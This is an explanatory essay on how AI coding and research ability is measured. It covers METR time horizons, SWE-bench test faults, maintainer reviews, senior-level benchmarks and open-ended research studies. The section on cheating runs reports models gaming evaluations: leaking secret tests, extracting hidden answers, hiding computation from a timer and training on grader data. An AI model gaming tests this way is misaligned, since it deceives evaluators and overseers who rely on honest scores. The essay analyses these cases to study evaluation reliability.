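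The result also depends on how hard the human testers tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines the horizon differently, based on the point where the model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. The horizon comes out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the two curves barely cross, which means Claude had roughly caught up with the testers. But METR has acknowledged that it didn't give the testers very strong incentives. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon under this definition would be only 36 minutes. METR's own definition is far less fragile because it doesn't use the testers' success rates in this way, but it still depends on the same testers.

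### How far the numbers move

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These long tasks, which matter most for current models, had the fewest human measurements. METR had human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The estimates for some models changed considerably. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because the tasks were different and results vary from run to run. Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. Its 95% confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, which is still wide. If β stays at 0.405, the original interval implies a success rate between 30% and 64% on an eight-hour task.

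METR's statistical choices can also change the values. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

The growth rate is more robust than the individual values. METR describes growth with a doubling time D, measured in days:

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days elapsed / D)

With the new suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it is doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, which is equivalent to about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

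D would change if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

D also depends on the starting date. In the same January 2026 update, it was 196 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Anyone projecting the trend has to choose between them. A year of growth multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 if D is 196 days and by about 17 if D is 89 days.

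The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, which may not be true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a much smaller improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where small changes in ability can change the horizon substantially.

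### Runs that cheat

A model can get a passing score without doing the task. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

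METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The values are so far apart because the suite has few long tasks, and how METR treats the runs on those tasks largely determines where the curve crosses 50%. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may understate its ability. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, and the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives a horizon of nearly seven working weeks, but some of that would reflect skill at finding answers rather than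 at engineering.

The standard method seems the most sensible for comparing a model with an engineer, because an employer would not accept a copied answer as finished work. But it measures what the model did under those particular instructions, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. METR considered none of the three values robust. To judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

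Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview. On the training task, the model moved the real computation into a part of the code that the timer didn't cover, so the timed part only looked up the result. On the forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these runs, and people checked all the runs with top scores. These checks become more important as models improve, because one undetected trick can be counted as weeks of human work.

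### A week-long task and a week at work

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A 40-hour task might be debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

An engineer's week rarely consists of one 40-hour task. It might contain twenty tasks of about two hours each, such as reviewing a colleague's change, finding out why a test fails on one machine, or agreeing with another team on what a feature should do. By the formula, Opus 4.5 would complete 63% of two-hour tasks, or twelve or thirteen out of twenty. If the tasks were independent, its chance of completing all twenty would be about one in 12,000. The formula gives it a 22% chance of completing a single 40-hour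 task. Neither figure is the probability that the model could do the engineer's job for a week. Engineers make mistakes too, but they usually find out, ask somebody and try again, and a test with one final score doesn't measure that.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR wrote clear instructions for them and chose results that a program could check, whereas engineers often work with other people towards goals that nobody has fully defined. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Later sections on code review and unclear assignments examine these two problems.

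Figures from real work suggest that horizons there are much shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in October 2026, agents at the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two data points, but Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's data. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours several months earlier.

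Part of that gap probably exists because the two sources compare models with different people. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the company's code, while METR timed newcomers. If this difference alone makes real-world horizons ten times shorter than the benchmark's, they would follow the same path about 14 months later, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

Naam argues that the gap is widening instead, because OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. But four months is short, and employees may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. To find out whether the gap is growing, somebody would need to run old and new models on the same real tasks, with times from people who know the code.

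## Would an engineering team accept code that passes the tests?

An engineering team would often reject code that passes the tests. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have turned down about half of them. Those fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models seem to do better. But tests still cover only part of what an engineering team cares about. Some correct code also fails the tests, so a benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's ability.

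### How a benchmark grades a patch

A patch is a set of edits to a codebase. SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports that people have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model never sees the tests. When the model has finished, a program runs two sets of tests on the edited code:

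- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the patch fixes the bug.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything they cover.

A patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes, so one that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as no patch.

For the online shop's slow page, a fail-to-pass test might open the page of a customer with 10,000 orders and require it to load within a second. The pass-to-pass tests might check that the page lists the right orders. An agent could make the page load instantly by saving each customer's list once and never updating it. New orders wouldn't appear, but every test would still pass unless one of them added an order and then checked that it appeared.

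### What reviewers look for

A careful reviewer would probably catch the frozen list, and might also object to things that no customer would ever notice. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, worked with maintainers to write down what they check before they accept a change:

- The patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else.
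- It meets the project's build and formatting rules.
- Its own new tests would detect the bug if it came back.
- It edits only what it needs to.
- Other people can read the code, and it follows the project's conventions.

A program can check some of these. For example, Cognition checks whether an agent's new tests work by running them on the original, broken code, where they should fail.

Conventions and design are harder to check. One of Cognition's tasks asks for a new function that prints warnings and requires every warning in the program to go through it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then wrote the remaining lines directly to the same output. A user would see no difference, and no test of the program's present behaviour would reveal the problem. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would end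 up there. Under the maintainer's criteria, bypassing the function is a reason to refuse the patch.

### METR's two reviews

METR's first study, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

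Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other quality problems. One had passed even though it didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four patches acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. So a patch that nobody would merge can still save work, at least before counting the time it takes to read it.

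Four patches is a very small sample, and METR's staff judged them, not the maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had checked. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

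The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had really merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own project's earlier decisions, about a third of the time. METR adjusted the models' results for this:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon dropped from about 50 minutes to about 8.

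METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the true share of good patches, q, satisfies 0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q), so q is about 41%, not 50%, and the adjusted rate is too high. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted rates are too low. I expect neither error is large enough to remove the 24-point gap.

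Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. How often each reason came up varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. The repairs were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

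It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### Tests that reject correct code

METR also checked whether the automatic tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. OpenAI found far more such errors when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

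OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each. It concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

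Some tests require details that the model couldn't know. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a patch that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. Other tests cover more than the report describes. One change to the mathematics library sympy fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

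A model may still pass such tests if it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the problem description left out and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI found signs of memorised problems or solutions in every leading model it examined, including its own.

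OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' remaining failures. But its examples are easy to check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200. By July, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

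Some of the faults make the tests easier to pass. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was low coverage, meaning that the tests check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete solution can pass. The figure from the agent-led review was 4.1%. Strict tests lower scores and loose tests raise them, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, and the balance can differ between models.

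The audits also slightly weaken METR's result. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject, so wrongly failed patches would make the gap look bigger than it is. METR's correction for this barely changed the result, but it relied on those 31 patches, which METR had not chosen at random. Even so, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

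### Newer tests of senior-level work

Three benchmarks from 2026 are meant to more closely resemble what experienced engineers do. Their highest scores are well below 100%, but each benchmark uses a different definition of success.

| Benchmark | Builder and its business | What the grading covers | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench | Snorkel AI, which sells data and test environments to AI developers, with university researchers | Correct behaviour and four checks of quality | Claude Opus 5.5: 39.3% (25 November 2026) |
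| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition, which sells Devin | Maintainers' criteria, some of which a patch must meet to score at all | Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5% (27 October 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Specific Labs, which licenses private company code and builds tests from it | Whether the agent's work resolves the task | Claude Fable 5.1: 38.8% (September 2026) |

Snorkel AI (2026) released Senior SWE-Bench in July with researchers at Princeton University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from changes that people made to 12 open-source projects. The requests read like messages from a colleague. In one request of about 550 characters, a database log keeps growing until someone restarts the system, although customers still receive their data, and the agent has to find the cause. For comparison, Snorkel AI shows a SWE-bench Pro task of nearly 5,900 characters that specifies what each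 new function should return.

For many of these bugs, the agent has to start the software, reproduce the fault and study logs or timing data, because reading the code isn't enough. For new features, a vague request allows many good solutions, so fixed tests would repeat the mistake in the pylint problem. Snorkel AI has another AI agent write tests to suit each solution, following an expert's instructions. Before using a task, Snorkel AI checks that this method accepts a known good solution three times out of three and rejects unchanged code every time.

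Two AI models then compare the patch with an expert's solution and grade its quality. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* results, Claude Opus 5.5 produced correct behaviour in 61.8% of its runs, but only 39.3% of its runs also met the quality standards, so more than a third of its working solutions failed on quality. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 60% and 36.8%.

The quality checks can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved correctly slightly more often than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 (46.8% to 44.2%), so a benchmark that only ran tests would have ranked it higher. But Opus 4.8 met all the standards in 30.5% of its runs, compared with 18.1% for Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that quality should be measured separately, although it relies on subjective judgments by two AI models, which Snorkel AI says it calibrated against human reviewers.

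Cognition relies more on people. For the original FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and decided which criteria would block a merge. Failing a blocking criterion gives a score of zero:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocking criterion; otherwise, weight of the criteria met / total weight

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and more criteria for thoroughness. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in similar code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. By Cognition's criteria, the share of patches that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as these scores, because a patch that passes every blocking criterion can still lose marks for lesser faults.

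Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Cognition keeps its tasks private to stop models from training on them. The claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks also comes from Cognition. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers the previous version.

Real-SWE deals with a different weakness, the use of public code that models may have seen. Scale AI had already tested models on private code in 2025. In its *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* results, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public projects but 14.9% on code from 18 start-ups, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, but the private tasks may simply have been harder.

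Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a company's invoices go out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect nothing. The agent must also respect individual customers' exemptions, and if the tax service rejects an address, the agent must report it without delaying the invoice. This looks much more like a company engineer's work than a 17-line repair does. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, with eight runs of each. If a model went from always failing one task to always solving it, its score would rise by ten points, twice Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

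### Does "senior" mean senior?

Snorkel AI has some basis for the name. Most of its tasks come from changes by people who had made at least 100 contributions to the project, and its expert reviewers average more than eight years' experience. Under career ladders such as GitLab's, senior engineers are also expected to handle vague requests like those in the tasks.

None of this compares a model with a senior engineer. A hundred contributions show familiarity with a project, which a mid-level engineer could acquire in a year or two. All 23 entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard are AI models, and the results that Cognition and Specific Labs publish don't include human engineers either. We therefore can't tell from a score of 39.3% whether Claude Opus 5.5 is below senior level. A senior engineer who had never seen the code, received the same short message and couldn't ask questions might also fail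 many of the tasks. METR's maintainers, after all, turned down nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

A benchmark's builders also decide how strict it is. Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 26.3% on FrontierCode 2.0. In 80% of the newer version's tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding missed edge cases. Some of the merged human work might therefore fail the benchmark. Scores can also change without a new version number. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.0% on an early Snorkel AI leaderboard and 30.5% in November, with the same scaffold and effort setting.

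A fair comparison would give the same tasks to senior engineers, some new to the code and some familiar with it, and grade their patches anonymously by the same rules. Without such a comparison, "senior" describes the style of the tasks, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing models with each other.

### What if the agent gets review comments?

Human engineers often revise a patch after a colleague asks for changes. The human patches in METR's 2026 study were finished versions that the projects had merged, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR notes this difference and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

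This reply is convincing for many rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 could almost certainly have corrected its long warning after a one-sentence comment, yet the patch would get zero on FrontierCode. Most of the faults in METR's 2025 study, such as missing documentation, were also easy to point out.

Figures from ordinary use are much higher than METR's. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) gives merge rates of 81.2% for agents' pull requests with one human reviewer and 80.3% for those with several people involved. Feedback probably explains some of the difference, but people also choose which jobs to give an agent, and a person working alone may accept code that a large project would refuse. The figures also don't show how often somebody later had to undo or repair the merged code.

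Comments help less when the patch doesn't solve the problem. To explain why the frozen order list is wrong, a reviewer has to work out that it will hide new orders, which may be the hardest part of the job. A reviewer who misses the fault will approve the patch.

Reviewing also takes an engineer's time. Suppose a task would take an engineer 78 minutes, the average in METR's 2025 study, and each round of review takes 15. If the agent needs three rounds, the engineer saves 33 minutes. If it needs six, reviewing takes 12 minutes longer than doing the task would have. A junior engineer needs review too, but will probably remember the comments next month. An agent usually starts its next task without them unless somebody adds them to its written instructions. Even written instructions have limits, since FrontierCode's agents already receive each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and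 style.

METR suggests testing this directly by comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. For an employer, the most useful result would be how much reviewer time each accepted change takes.

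## Can models choose what to work on and manage long, unclear tasks?

Models can now do many tasks in which a person sets the goal and leaves the method open. They do worse when they also have to choose the goal, or notice partway through a long project that it isn't making progress. There is little evidence on either ability because both are unusually hard to test.

Judgement and self-directed work are much of what separates a senior engineer from a junior one. Judgement means choosing goals, approaches and standards when the instructions don't specify them. Self-directed work means planning and completing a long, unclear assignment without guidance. Researchers often call their own kind of judgement "research taste", which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

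### Why judgement is hard to test

Suppose the online shop has twenty complaints from customers, and its owner wants to know whether an agent can pick the right one to fix first. An evaluator needs an answer key to score the agent's choice. The evaluator could tell the agent to pick the problem that loses the most sales, then check its choice against the sales figures. But then the evaluator has already done the hard part of the job, which was deciding that lost sales matter most. Without that rule, both the agent and whoever marks its answer have to use judgement, and two good engineers may disagree.

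Waiting to see what happens doesn't fully solve the problem. If the shop fixes the slow page and sales rise, nobody learns whether fixing the checkout would have raised them more.

Scientists already judge open-ended work by peer review, but its verdicts vary a lot. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those accepted.

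### Anthropic's figures for open-ended tasks

In June 2026, Anthropic published success rates for its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It classified the tasks as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. In an open-ended task, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

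The chart covers models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about Anthropic's post, gives approximate values for all four groups.

| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Below 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Below 40% | Above 80% |
| Open-ended | Below 20% | 76% |

Anthropic says the rate on open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, so it must have been about 26% in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 was the company's best model. The difference between trivial and open-ended tasks shrank from roughly 60 points to 14.

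One of Anthropic's examples shows what "open-ended" means here. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. The cause was hard to find, but the goal was clear and Claude could check whether the crashes had stopped. Anthropic says that people still supply the goal, and that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose one.

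The figures have other weaknesses. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and if the engineer doesn't notice them either, the session counts as a success. Employees also choose which work to hand over, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it assigned sessions to the four groups, so "open-ended" may have covered easier work in May than in September. OpenAI's internal estimates also rose but are much lower. Its agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié*.

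### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers. The company selected sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open question, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that held up the work. It showed various Claude models everything up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each model's idea was better than the researcher's.

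In 129 such moments, Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Because of this selection effect, even a model with the same judgement as the researchers should win more than half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like.

To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, we can estimate how often it would win over a mixture of both kinds:

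share of wins = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

Here d is the share of decisions that are detours. The model wins half the time only if d is about 0.68. If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins 29% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because many decisions in real sessions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, but it suggests that the researchers' judgement was still better overall in early 2026.

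The judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's. This hindsight biases the test towards the model at the detours and towards the researcher everywhere else. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested at the same moments.

A model that loses most of these comparisons could still be useful. If a researcher asks it for a suggestion before each step and can recognise a good one, they avoid some of the detours.

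### Research with a known target

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic measured their progress between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

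share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project. Kirgis and colleagues list it among verifiable tasks, because a program could score every attempt. Both descriptions are fair, since the agents designed all the experiments themselves but never had to decide what would count as progress.

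An outside test of Mythos Preview came somewhat closer to ordinary research. The tester, whom Anthropic doesn't name in the system card, gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem that the tester's own researchers had already solved. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights the solution depended on, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found.

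That estimate comes from people working on a simplified version of the problem, since nobody timed a person on the full version. Five insights within a single problem are also too few to measure the difference between two models.

Mythos Preview missed the last insight and didn't complete the task. The tester blamed a lack of time, but also said the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The model had time for only a few experiments, so the result may understate its ability. But the problem was well defined, gave quick and clear feedback, and depended little on other code or earlier research. This made it easier for AI than most research is, so the result may also overstate the model's ability.

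Anthropic looked into claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries on its own and found them overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full sequence of events left it unclear who deserved the credit. The model's contributions were real, but an impressive result is weak evidence of judgement without a record of who made the important decisions.

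### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents no target to reach. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave it to an agent. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't have seen the answer in training or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

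One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and nothing warns the user. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change in harmless ways.

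The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for graphics chips, its own computer and full internet access. The original authors didn't hint at promising approaches. Everything from reading the literature to writing the final paper was up to the agent.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews from online tools by email. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

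Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1. The reviewers objected to small or hand-picked data, poorly motivated experiments and dense writing. In the alarm paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

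The logs show how the agents got there:

- They gave up too early. The agent on the personality paper had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, on the basis of small tests, and never changed direction again.
- They reacted to criticism by claiming less. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and gave too much weight to an outside tool that was more lenient.
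- They managed their resources badly. Both used less than half of their $3,000, although they could check the balance at any time and their papers didn't meet their own standard.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

An engineering manager would recognise most of these faults in a hardworking new employee who needs weekly check-ins. The agents could do each step, but they didn't check whether the whole project was still worth finishing.

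To check whether the scaffold had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a better, real-world dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The predictions were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering but broadly right about their judgement.

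Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they published the reviews and the logs they could release. The rules required a paper, which may have led the alarm agent to present its failure as a finding.

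A larger problem is that nobody gave the same task to a person. The original researchers had worked on these questions for months, and a capable researcher who was new to the subject might also have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. So the study doesn't show that the agents are worse than an engineer at a given level. The logs are better evidence of a gap than the scores, because the agents stopped exploring after five hours with most of a week left, and few researchers would do that.

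### Newer tests of research taste

Sherburn's TasteVal, from October 2026, does include people. It has eight research tasks, and separates taste from coding by having the model choose the experiments while a fixed coding agent carries them out. The measure is how little computing a model needs to match an expert:

compute multiplier = computing the expert used to reach a score / computing the model used to reach the same score

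At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours on one chip, the model would need about 17 hours. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, a rate of 16 times a year. Measured by final scores, their performance doubles only every 14.6 months (1.8 times a year) and shows no recent acceleration. Both trends can be true if extra experiments bring diminishing returns. When an expert would need twice as much computing to gain a few more points, a model that scores a few points higher appears twice as good by the multiplier. The multiplier's growth is therefore a poor guide to how much the research itself is improving.

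TasteVal and the shadow evaluations are consistent with each other, even without taking the newer model into account, because in TasteVal someone else has chosen the problem and the model gets a score that shows how it is doing.

Choosing a problem still seems harder for models than working on it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is the same pattern, although political science is very different from engineering and few engineers have to choose questions as well as a leading scholar does.

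A much larger study let AI agents run their own research for twelve weeks, ending in November 2026. People set broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and published 936 studies. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of comparable human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

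The ratings in the same study differed less. Two AI judges gave the human papers 7.45 out of 10 for novelty and the agents' papers 7.05, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents scored higher on rigour. AI judges may reward a well-written paper more than an original one, so the count of new ideas seems more useful. Small budgets may also have led the agents to choose small models.

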